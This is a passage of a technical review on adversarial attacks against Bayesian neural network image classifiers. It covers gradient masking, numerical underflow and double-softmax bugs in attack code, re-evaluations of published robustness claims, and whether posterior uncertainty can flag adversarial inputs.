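### Attacking the network at the posterior mean

An attack needs less compute if it makes no draws from the posterior. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set every weight to its posterior mean, attacked the resulting ordinary network with FGSM, and applied the perturbations to the Bayesian network. They tested this on convolutional networks fitted by variational inference, averaging predictions over 50 draws to score each image.

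On MNIST, the shortcut was about as effective as FGSM with five draws. It took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for FGSM, so the paper reports that it uses 4.2 times fewer resources. On FashionMNIST, it matched FGSM with seven draws. It also beat a ten-step PGD attack that used one draw per step, but PGD with more draws was mostly stronger.

Running PGD on the mean network worked less well than running FGSM, because the extra steps overfitted to that one network. The mean network and the average therefore did not share exactly the same decision boundary, although they would under Kristiadi and colleagues' linear approximation. Däubener and colleagues recommend their method as a low-compute baseline for comparing many models, but supporting a claim of robustness requires a stronger attack.

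An attacker can also use the mean network to find a starting point. When Feng and colleagues attacked a dropout network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the gradients shrank during a 40-step attack, so they first attacked the network with dropout switched off. From those perturbed images, they ran 40 more steps against the dropout network's uncertainty, with ten draws per step. Accuracy fell to 2%. This approach helps because the gradients may be useful at the perturbed image even if they are useless at the original.

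### Attacks that do not need the gradient

If the gradient itself is uninformative, the attacker can search without it. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried three ways of doing so:

- A zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from small changes in the input and the resulting changes in the loss, then runs FGSM or PGD with the estimate.
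- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian network's predictions and attacks the imitation.
- A genetic attack starts with random perturbations within the budget and scores each by the loss it causes. It keeps the winners of random pairings, combines them, mutates some of the results at random and repeats.

The attacks targeted networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, at a budget of 0.1. HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD, but the genetic attack found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. The surrogate attack also did considerably better than PGD on these networks, while the zeroth-order attack did about as well. On FashionMNIST, at a budget of 0.05, the genetic attack was again the strongest against HMC, but PGD was the strongest against the other approximations.

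Yuan and colleagues take this as support for the theory that the average gradient vanishes under an accurate posterior. But their PGD took only five steps, with 100 draws at each, so most of its computation went into reducing noise and little into moving the image. They did not report a longer attack with fewer draws per step, which might have closed part of the gap. They also note that the HMC networks remained considerably more robust than ordinary networks usually are, but a random search over 784 pixels is a weak test of that. Their experiment does establish that adversarial examples existed for many images where the gradient attack had found none.

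### Masked gradients and their signs

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of masked gradients. A gradient can be missing or wrong, for example because of numerical error. It can be random, so that one draw misrepresents it. Or it can vanish or explode in a very deep computation. They list five signs that something of the kind has happened:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
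- An attack that does not use the gradient does better than one that does.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these signs should be impossible if a white-box attack works properly. The HMC networks in Yuan and colleagues' experiment show the second one.

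*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that such checks have become a requirement for research on stochastic defences. But in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some masked gradients show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

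Bayesian neural networks are particularly prone to masked gradients caused by ordinary programming errors, because most attack software assumes a single deterministic network. Feng and colleagues found such errors in the code behind several published claims of robustness, and the claims did not hold once the errors were corrected.

### The double softmax

A classifier's last layer produces logits $z_k$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Attack packages usually take logits as input and apply the softmax inside the loss. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so it has to apply the softmax earlier. If the programmer passes these averages to a standard package, the package treats them as logits and applies a second softmax.

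With ten classes and averaged probabilities $p_k$, the loss becomes

$$L' = -p_y + \ln\sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{p_k}$$

Because the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this loss can only range from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas the correct loss would range from zero to infinity. If the network gives the right class a probability of 1, the sum is $e + 9 = 11.72$, its logarithm is 2.46, and the loss is 1.46. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the loss is 2.46. The second softmax in effect turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.085.

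Feng and colleagues say this weakens the attack, but how much it does so on its own is less clear, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. With two classes, the doubled loss is $\ln(1 + e^{1-2p})$. Like the correct loss, it falls whenever $p$ rises, so the two gradients have the same signs everywhere, apart from rounding. With ten classes, the signs match only approximately, because the doubled loss also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. The fault matters more for attacks that use the gradient's size. Feng and colleagues corrected it together with other faults, so their results do not isolate its effect.

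### Logits too large for 32-bit arithmetic

Large logits can stop an attack completely. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds that of its only serious rival by $m$. The rival's probability is then about $e^{-m}$, and the true class has probability $p_y$. The loss gradient is the true logit's gradient multiplied by $p_y - 1$, plus the rival logit's gradient multiplied by the rival's probability. These two multipliers have the same size and opposite signs.

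Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart just below 1. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on ballot-reading software, notes that the smallest positive 32-bit number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$.

| Gap | Exact size of both factors | Stored factor, true logit | Stored factor, rival logit | Size after dividing logits by 100 |
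|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.48 |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.45 |
| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the true label's logit exceeds the rival's by 20, the computer rounds the true label's probability to exactly 1 and loses half of the gradient. The attacker can still see how to raise the rival's logit but not how to lower the true label's, so the attack moves in a distorted direction. At a gap of 110, the whole gradient rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD stays at its random starting point. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also points out that taking the sign cannot restore a gradient already rounded to zero.

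Feng and colleagues re-examined the networks of Carbone and colleagues and of Bortolussi and colleagues, and found zero gradients for a large fraction of images. They divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then scored the perturbed images on the original network. Scoring has to use the original logits because dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence, and hence its influence on the average, even though its answer stays the same.

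Numerical underflow is easy to mistake for the cancellation that the theory predicts, since both produce a zero average gradient. An experimenter can tell them apart by checking the gradients of individual draws, which are substantial but offset one another under cancellation, and are already zero under underflow.

Däubener and colleagues met the same problem in their own networks and switched to a loss based on differences between logits, which does not flatten as confidence grows. For a defender who averages probabilities, the attacker can do something similar with logarithms. If $\bar p_k$ is the averaged probability of class $k$, the attacker maximises

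$$\max_{k \ne y} \ln \bar p_k - \ln \bar p_y$$

This is positive exactly when the defender answers wrongly. To avoid underflow, the program must compute each $\ln \bar p_k$ from the draws' log-probabilities without first converting them to probabilities.

### Normalisation layers and step sizes

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activity of each unit. These layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training, and stored values at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout needs dropout to stay in training mode at prediction time, and some software switches both layers with one setting. A programmer who turns dropout on may therefore leave normalisation in training mode as well.

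The prediction for one image then depends on the other images in its batch. Feng and colleagues found this in an experiment on detecting adversarial images that ran clean, noisy and attacked images through the network in separate batches. The detector could have told the groups apart by their batch statistics.

A PGD step can be too large or too small. In the code for another defence, Feng and colleagues found a step size of at least 10,000, although pixel values range from 0 to 1. A step that large moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its allowed range, so the attack never tests the values in between. For example, if the loss peaks when a pixel changes by 0.1 and the budget is 0.3, the attack jumps between changes of −0.3 and 0.3 and misses the peak. Feng and colleagues used a step of a tenth of the budget instead. If the step size multiplied by the number of steps is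 less than the budget, the attack may never reach the edge of the epsilon-ball.

### Recommendations for evaluating a Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues draw seven recommendations from these faults.

1. **Use the strongest suitable attack, and target the loss of the average.** The defender answers from the average, so the attacker should optimise against it.
2. **Check for a double softmax.** Every earlier implementation they examined had one.
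3. **Fix the normalisation layers but keep dropout and other random parts on.** The attacker then faces the same model that the defender uses.
4. **Monitor the gradients throughout the attack.** When they reach zero the program runs on without an error message, and the experimenter records a high robust accuracy.
5. **Increase the budget until the model breaks.** Every classifier must fail at a large enough budget. If the model survives, the experimenter should attack a deterministic network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed draws, which takes randomness out of the problem.
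6. **Try AutoAttack if PGD fails.** This suite combines several attacks, so a model that happens to defeat one may not defeat the others. It is not a final test either, since the multi-resolution defence described earlier did far better under AutoAttack than under an attack designed for it.
7. **Design the attack for the whole prediction pipeline.** A defender who rejects uncertain inputs can catch an attack that only changes the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore spend 40 steps on causing an error and another 40 on lowering the model's uncertainty, within the same budget.

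Athalye and colleagues add that, when several attacks are combined, an image should count as robust only if none of them fools the model on it. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test images, robust accuracy measured with either attack alone is 50%, but the true figure is 0%.

More recent work focuses on the numerical faults. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces zero gradients in PyTorch to 32-bit arithmetic and to a lower-precision format that GPUs use for convolutions, so anyone checking gradients has to check the hardware settings as well as the code. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) derives a scaling factor for the loss that minimises rounding and underflow errors, whereas Feng and colleagues used a fixed divisor of 100. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks with this loss were stronger than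 attacks with cross-entropy or with several losses based on logits.

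## Do ordinarily trained Bayesian networks keep their accuracy under attack?

Ordinarily trained Bayesian networks do not keep their accuracy at the perturbation budgets most researchers use. Feng and colleagues ran PGD on Bayesian networks trained without adversarial examples, and every network's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. The answer is less clear at smaller budgets. Bortolussi and colleagues reported a large Bayesian advantage at a third of the usual MNIST budget, and Feng and colleagues do not report repeating that test. All the figures below are for a defender who averages the draws.

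### The favourable results

The main test by Bortolussi and colleagues compares three versions of a small fully connected network with one hidden layer of 512 units. They trained one version in the ordinary way, by stochastic gradient descent, one by variational inference and one by HMC. They then attacked each version with FGSM, with 15 steps of PGD, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally works on the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. They averaged each gradient over 50 posterior draws and set the budget at 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

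| Dataset | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST | Variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST | HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

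Under PGD attack on MNIST, the HMC network lost 5 percentage points of accuracy and the ordinary network lost 65. HMC ranked first and ordinary training last on both datasets.

The HMC network was much worse on clean images, though, misclassifying 8.6% of the MNIST test set compared with 1.6% for the ordinary network. Sacrificing clean accuracy can make a network more robust without any averaging. Feng and colleagues cite an example from Blaas and Roberts (2021), who varied the prior of a variational network. A narrow prior kept the output from changing quickly as the input changed, which made the network more robust but left it unable to fit the data. A wide prior had the opposite effect. In the test above, the HMC network had a Gaussian prior, which penalises large weights, while the settings listed for the ordinary network include no such penalty. A fairer comparison would have used a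 single network with a penalty strong enough to bring its clean accuracy down to about 91%.

This objection applies less to the variational network, which lost only one point of clean accuracy on MNIST and had 50.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 33.4% for the ordinary network.

The attacks may also have been too weak. PGD lowered the HMC network's accuracy by only 1.2 points more than FGSM did, and the ordinary network's by only 4.2 points more. In a later test by Feng and colleagues, an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST kept 37% accuracy under FGSM and 1% under PGD. That test used a larger perturbation budget, a different design and 40 steps, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 15 steps of PGD may have made all three networks look more robust than they were. Bortolussi and colleagues also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. When a defence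 averages predictions, this attack is weaker than one that uses the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

The Carlini–Wagner result is evidence that ordinarily trained Bayesian networks keep their accuracy under attack, because the attack uses the gap between logits and so keeps working when a confident network's cross-entropy gradient has rounded to zero. The attack loses this advantage if the program gives it averaged probabilities instead of logits, because the gap between two probabilities also stops changing once they reach 1 and 0.

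### Accuracy that did not fall at all

The same six researchers, Carbone and colleagues, had reported even stronger results in 2020. Feng and colleagues quote them as finding that HMC networks on MNIST had 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, while variational networks had 93.6% and 93.8%.

Carbone and colleagues describe their HMC network as about 95% accurate on ordinary test images, so it appeared to do slightly better under attack than without one. It also appeared to do better against PGD, a many-step attack, than against FGSM, a one-step attack, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. The high accuracy under attack could have an innocent explanation. For example, the attacked images may have been an easier subset, or the researchers may have counted an image as safe if the network had already misclassified it. But when an attack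 doesn't lower a network's accuracy, the first thing to check is whether it changed the images in a way that could mislead the network.

### The study of more than a thousand networks

Bortolussi and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 Bayesian networks by HMC and variational inference, along with ordinary networks of the same designs, varying the width, depth, activation function and training settings. They wanted to test a prediction from their theory. If the average gradient vanishes as a network approaches the ideal limit, more accurate and wider Bayesian networks should be more robust. Earlier work on ordinary networks had found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool.

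On MNIST, HMC networks became more robust as their accuracy and width increased, as predicted. Variational networks also tended to become more robust with width, but their robustness fell somewhat as accuracy rose, as it did for ordinary networks. The researchers suggest that variational inference often underestimates uncertainty, which would make these networks behave more like a single network.

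This study did not measure robust accuracy. Its measure was the average change in the prediction,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|\bar p(x_j)-\bar p(\tilde x_j)\big\|_\infty$$

where $\bar p(x_j)$ is the list of averaged class probabilities for image $j$, $\tilde x_j$ is the attacked image, and the norm picks out the class whose probability changed most. A small change can matter more than a large one. In a two-class problem, if the true label drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the measure records 0.40 and the answer is still right. If it drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the measure records 0.10 and the answer is wrong.

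The trend has another possible explanation, because the only attack was FGSM. If a network's gradient rounds to zero, FGSM returns the original image and the measured change is exactly zero, which counts as perfect robustness. Accurate networks tend to be confident, and confidence comes from large logits, which cause this rounding. Width could have the same effect, because the logits grow roughly with the square root of the width if the prior gives every weight the same spread however wide the layer is. Masked gradients could therefore produce the pattern the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues found very large logits in networks trained with this group's code, but they did not re-examine the thousand networks, so this explanation is only a possibility.

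The budgets also differed between HMC, variational and ordinary networks, because the researchers chose them according to each method's average robustness. This doesn't affect trends within one method, but it makes the methods hard to compare, since a larger budget for HMC would understate its advantage and a smaller one would exaggerate it.

### The ZOO attack

To address the worry about gradients, Bortolussi and colleagues attacked the most accurate networks from this study with ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at nearby images. They chose ZOO because it had worked on networks whose gradients had vanished or were deliberately hidden. ZOO was much less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones, and least effective against those trained with HMC. They reused the attack settings from the larger study, so the budgets again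 differed between methods.

ZOO can still fail for some of the same reasons as a gradient attack. If the true label's probability rounds to exactly 1 at both nearby images, the two losses are equal and the estimated gradient is zero. The estimate is also noisy if each query uses new random draws. For example, if the true label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across draws and each query averages 50 of them, two queries of the same image typically differ by about 0.06 by chance, while a tiny change to one pixel usually has a far smaller effect. Using the same draws for both queries avoids this problem.

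Resistance to ZOO is also weak evidence of resistance to other gradient-free attacks. Yuan and colleagues found that a genetic attack was much more effective against HMC networks than a zeroth-order attack.

Feng and colleagues did not run ZOO on their own networks. They used only gradient-based attacks, because these were enough to break every model. If any attack finds a perturbation within the budget, the model is vulnerable on that image even if ZOO misses it. Their results are therefore a reason not to treat resistance to ZOO as proof of robustness, although they do not show that the particular networks that resisted ZOO would fail.

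### Other positive reports

Three papers from 2021 added support, though less than their number suggests.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues tested Bayesian versions of VGG, a standard convolutional design, and reported surprising robustness. They computed their attacks on a deterministic model, so they measured how well attacks made against an ordinary network transfer to a Bayesian one. The result is useful if the attacker has no access to the defended model, but a white-box attacker would use the Bayesian network's own gradients.

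In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues applied variational inference to the convolutional networks VGG and DenseNet. According to Feng and colleagues, Uchendu's group claimed only a marginal improvement over deterministic networks. Neither of these two groups released code that would let others check the attacks.

Zhang, Hua and colleagues added a penalty to Bayesian training to make the network more robust (*Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*). They released their code, which allowed Feng and colleagues to repeat the evaluation.

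### Running the attacks again

Feng and colleagues set out to examine every paper that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks, had public code and had not already been refuted. For the work of Carbone and colleagues, they trained networks with the published code and attacked them on MNIST with the faults corrected:

| Network | Figure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | As reported | Not given | 96.0% | 97.0% |
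| HMC | Re-run | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.19% |
| Variational | As reported | Not given | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational | Re-run | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

The variational network's accuracy was about 50% under a corrected FGSM attack but close to zero under 40 steps of PGD. A researcher who tested it only with FGSM would have reported considerable robustness.

The re-run used a budget of 0.3, the default in the published code. Feng and colleagues do not state the budget behind the reported figures they quote. If that budget was smaller, some of the fall in accuracy comes from the larger budget in the re-run rather than the corrections. They also made several corrections at once, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributed.

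The large logits may have come from the code's initialisation, which draws the starting mean of every variational weight from a standard normal distribution, however many inputs a unit has. In a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, the logits for an image of typical MNIST brightness would then start with a standard deviation of about 150. Training can shrink them, but gaps of that size between logits are large enough to make the whole gradient round to zero. An ordinary network initialised the same way would have the same problem, so the apparent robustness need not come from having a posterior.

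For the network of Zhang, Hua and colleagues, Feng and colleagues ran both the original attack and a corrected one:

| Budget | Attack | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | Original | 25.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.6% | 0.04% |

They chose an attack budget of 0.16 because the original paper had claimed the largest benefit there. The penalty's advantage was already fragile, since even the flawed version of PGD reduced accuracy to 11.4% at that budget.

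A 2021 paper by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues reported 40% accuracy for HMC on FashionMNIST at an attack budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues doubt this figure too, because the paper's code has two of the same faults. They would expect about 6% after correction, which is close to what their own HMC network scored, but they do not report re-running the original network.

### Has the original group replied?

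The final version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, published in a journal issue dated April 2025, does not answer the criticism. They do not cite Feng and colleagues, their attack still averages the gradients of separate draws, and they still conclude that Bayesian networks are more robust to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

The dates at least partly explain why the journal version neither rebuts nor concedes the criticism. The researchers submitted their last revision in February 2024, and the journal accepted it on 30 March and published it online that April. The 2025 date therefore doesn't mean that the group had considered the re-evaluation for a year and stood by its results.

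### Four inference methods against an ordinary network

Showing that earlier attacks were faulty does not establish that Bayesian networks in general are vulnerable, so Feng and colleagues also trained their own. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with a separate Gaussian for each weight, and function-space variational inference. The last of these is a newer method that fits the distribution over the functions a network computes instead of the distribution over its weights. They attacked with 40 steps of PGD at the usual budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent under FGSM, then under PGD:

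| Training | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 / 0.57 | 32.8 / 6.73 | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 / 0.52 | 18.5 / 5.37 | 26.5 / 4.23 |
| Variational, Gaussian per weight | 2.6 / 0.64 | 14.0 / 5.50 | 37.2 / 5.25 |
| Variational, function-space | 41.9 / 0.60 | 23.9 / 5.45 | 43.9 / 5.18 |
| Ordinary | 37.2 / 1.10 | 34.7 / 8.02 | 24.0 / 4.74 |

The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks are small convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s. On each dataset, the networks' clean accuracies differ by at most about 1.3 points, so this comparison doesn't have the seven-point gap that complicates the earlier MNIST result.

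Under PGD, the methods do not differ enough to matter to a defender. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary network did slightly better than all four Bayesian ones. On MNIST, it also did better than HMC, but only by about half a percentage point (1.10% accuracy against 0.57%). ResNet-18 versions on MNIST and FashionMNIST also ended at about 5% accuracy or less, whichever method trained them.

Results under FGSM differ widely from those under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the function-space network kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM and the ordinary network 24.0%, so a paper that used only FGSM could have concluded that Bayesian inference nearly doubles robustness. Under PGD, the difference is less than half a point. On MNIST, FGSM ranks the function-space network first and the other variational network last, 39 points apart, but PGD leaves both with about 0.6%. Any claim about a new prior or inference method that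 rests on FGSM alone, including the trend across the thousand networks, therefore deserves little weight.

Feng and colleagues say they did not tune their attacks to push accuracy to zero, but believe this would be possible. A better attack could only lower the measured accuracy, so their negative result is more reliable than the earlier positive ones, which hold only if the attacks used were close to the best available.

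Feng and colleagues credit Arno Blaas with the first evidence against the claim. In his 2021 Oxford thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, Blaas compared an HMC network with a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and saw no difference in robustness. He had worked on the robustness of Gaussian processes with Patane and Laurenti, who co-authored the theorem, so the doubts did not come only from outsiders.

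### Smaller budgets

A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is a severe test. Feng and colleagues chose the usual budgets partly because they make ordinary models fail completely, so tests at these budgets can miss a moderate improvement. If averaging raised the budget a network can withstand from 0.05 to 0.15, the network would be much harder to attack, but its accuracy at 0.3 would still be close to zero.

The two sides' main figures could therefore both be correct. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, the average withstood an attack budget of 0.1 but not one of 0.3, and the HMC network that kept 86.4% at 0.1 might do the same.

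In an appendix, Feng and colleagues report that Bayesian networks were not markedly more robust than ordinary ones at any attack budget they tested. They attacked both kinds of network at budgets from very small up to the usual values, varied the width of the prior, the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training, and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy at each budget. Results at small budgets varied a great deal with these settings and with the random seed, but at the largest budgets the settings made almost no difference because every model failed.

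This weakens the result at 0.1 without refuting it. The table from Bortolussi and colleagues appears to show only one network per training method. If changing the seed or the weight decay can shift robust accuracy substantially, that is weak evidence that Bayesian inference caused the difference. However, wide ranges could also hide a small but real advantage. A supporter could also reasonably object that the appendix tests the wrong design, since its networks were convolutional, while the one at issue was fully connected and the theorem applies most clearly to fully connected networks.

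A fairly undemanding experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would train the 512-unit network both by HMC and in the ordinary way, with several seeds each, and add a weight penalty to the ordinary version until the clean accuracies matched. They would then attack the loss of the averaged prediction, with the logits rescaled, at budgets from 0.02 to 0.3. If the Bayesian network was still more accurate under these attacks, its advantage would be real, and a plot of accuracy against budget would show how large an attack it takes to remove that advantage. Testing an average of separately trained ordinary networks as well would show whether the posterior adds anything to averaging alone.

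### How good was the HMC?

The theory concerns the true posterior, so the HMC results matter most to it. Neither side's HMC runs were long enough to say much about the true posterior. These are the settings the researchers list for MNIST:

| | Bortolussi and colleagues, robustness table | Bortolussi and colleagues, gradient plots | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 hidden layer of 512 | 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | Small convolutional |
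| Training images | 60,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Leapfrog steps per draw | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Step size | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Step size × steps | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Draws kept | 250 | 500 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.4% | About 95% | 99.26% or about 96% |

If the data do not constrain a weight, it can drift from one draw to the next by roughly the step size times the number of steps, assuming the usual random push with a variance of 1 and no later adjustment of the step size. In the run by Feng and colleagues, that distance is 0.02, or about 0.2 over 100 draws if successive pushes are independent. Under a prior that lets weights range over about one unit, those draws cover a small neighbourhood and may resemble samples around a single solution. The whole run, including 100 discarded draws, took about 4,000 gradient passes over 10,000 images. The run by Izmailov and colleagues, on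 a larger network, took more than 60 million gradient passes.

The clean accuracy entry in the last column reflects conflicting figures in the paper by Feng and colleagues. Their results table gives the HMC network 99.26% on MNIST, but the appendix that describes the training gives around 96%. The network's size is also unclear, because their discussion mentions 100,000 parameters while the layers listed in the appendix add up to at least 430,000. The results table also includes HMC on FashionMNIST, but the appendix describes HMC only on MNIST. They do not explain these differences, and the appendix may describe a different run from the one in the table.

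The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.57%, far below chance, whether it started at 96% or 99.26%. The conflict between the two starting figures matters more when the result is used as evidence against the theory, because it leaves unclear which network was tested and how much data its posterior was based on.

These experiments show fairly clearly that when a defender uses only short HMC runs, variational inference or dropout, an attacker who knows the distribution will, at the usual budgets, defeat the averaged prediction about as thoroughly as an ordinary network. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still open for large networks with well-sampled posteriors, because few researchers have the computing power to sample them.

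## Whether uncertainty can reveal an adversarial input

A Bayesian network that gives a wrong answer may still be safe to use if its uncertainty is high, because the defender can then refuse to answer and pass the image to a person. Defenders hope that adversarial images lie away from the training data, where training does not force the networks drawn from the posterior to agree. Several early experiments seemed to confirm this, but their attackers tried only to change the label. An attacker who also tries to lower the uncertainty usually gets past the check.

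### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The entropy of a list of class probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. For a Bayesian network, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, H\big(p(y \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

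The expected data uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which network was right. It is high for a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The mutual information measures how much we would learn about the weights from the true label. If all the draws give the same probabilities, learning the label gives no reason to prefer one draw over another, so the mutual information is zero. A defender who wants to reject inputs based only on disagreement between the draws uses this quantity, which is the epistemic uncertainty.

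Here is the split for a two-class problem with two draws. The second and third columns give each draw's probability for the true label:

| Image | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Total | Expected data | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Attacked, one draw fooled | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
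| Attacked, both draws fooled | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

Mutual information can distinguish an attack that fools only half of the sampled networks from an ambiguous image. But no threshold on mutual information or entropy can separate a confident correct prediction from an attack that makes every sampled network confident of the same wrong class, because both measures depend on how the probability is spread across the classes and not on which class gets it.

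Detection therefore depends on whether such perturbations exist within the budget and whether the attacker can find them. The transfer experiments are a bad sign for the defender because a single perturbation often fooled nearly every network trained on the same photographs.

### Two conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018) prove in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that a Bayesian network with perfect uncertainty would have no adversarial examples, under a narrower definition than usual. A prediction counts as confident if the probability of one class exceeds $1-c$, where $c$ might be 0.1. An adversarial example is either a confident prediction on an input far from all the training data, or a small perturbation that turns one confident prediction into a confident prediction of another class. A wrong prediction below this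 threshold does not count, because the defender would reject it.

The theorem has two conditions:

1. **The network has the right invariances and fits the data perfectly.** Its output does not change under any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways. Every draw gives each training label a probability of 1.
2. **Uncertainty rises fast enough away from the data.** Around each training point, and each transformed copy of it, there is a small ball in which the averaged prediction stays confident. Everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information exceeds $H(c)$, the entropy of a prediction split $c$ to $1-c$.

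The proof rules out adversarial examples both inside and outside the balls. Inside one of the balls, the averaged prediction is confident of the training point's label, so a perturbation that stays there cannot change the class. The balls exist because the output is continuous and equals 0 or 1 at the training point. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds $H(c)$, and so does the total uncertainty, which is at least as large. In a two-class problem, the averaged probability must then lie between $c$ and $1-c$, so the prediction is not confident.

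The proof of safety relies mainly on the second condition. The first makes the model useful, because without it a model could be safe by rejecting everything except near-copies of its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A network unaffected by rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both. A Bayesian network without that invariance would reject most points on both spheres.

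Gal and Smith stress that they have not proved such a network exists. The second condition is very close to the conclusion, since it assumes that the model is confident only near the data. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. If the balls are much smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker can make the defender reject almost any image.

The required disagreement is also large. With $c = 0.1$, the mutual information has to exceed 0.325 everywhere outside the balls. Two draws with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.368, which is just enough, but two draws with 0.8 and 0.2 give only 0.193.

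### Gaps in the uncertainty

Gal and Smith conclude that real networks fail the second condition, because under approximate inference the uncertainty doesn't rise quickly enough as inputs move away from the data. They regard coverage as a smaller problem, because convolutional networks have low uncertainty on ordinary test images and generalise well.

One experiment used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to two numbers and reconstructs it from them, to map MNIST images onto a plane. The researchers turned a grid of points on the plane back into images and measured the mutual information at each, which is high when networks sampled from the posterior disagree about the label. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), uncertainty was high everywhere far from the training digits. Monte Carlo dropout left "holes", regions where the images looked like no digit but the sampled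 networks agreed.

An attacker can search for these holes without gradients by listing the grid points farthest from the data and keeping those with low uncertainty. In a test with only 15 images, this search produced meaningless images that a dropout network classified with a probability above 0.9 in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. An ensemble of separately initialised dropout networks had fewer holes.

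The map covers only images that the autoencoder can produce from two numbers. An MNIST attacker can change 784 pixels independently, and most such changes produce images that the autoencoder cannot. The lack of holes in HMC's map is therefore weak evidence about the images an attacker would make.

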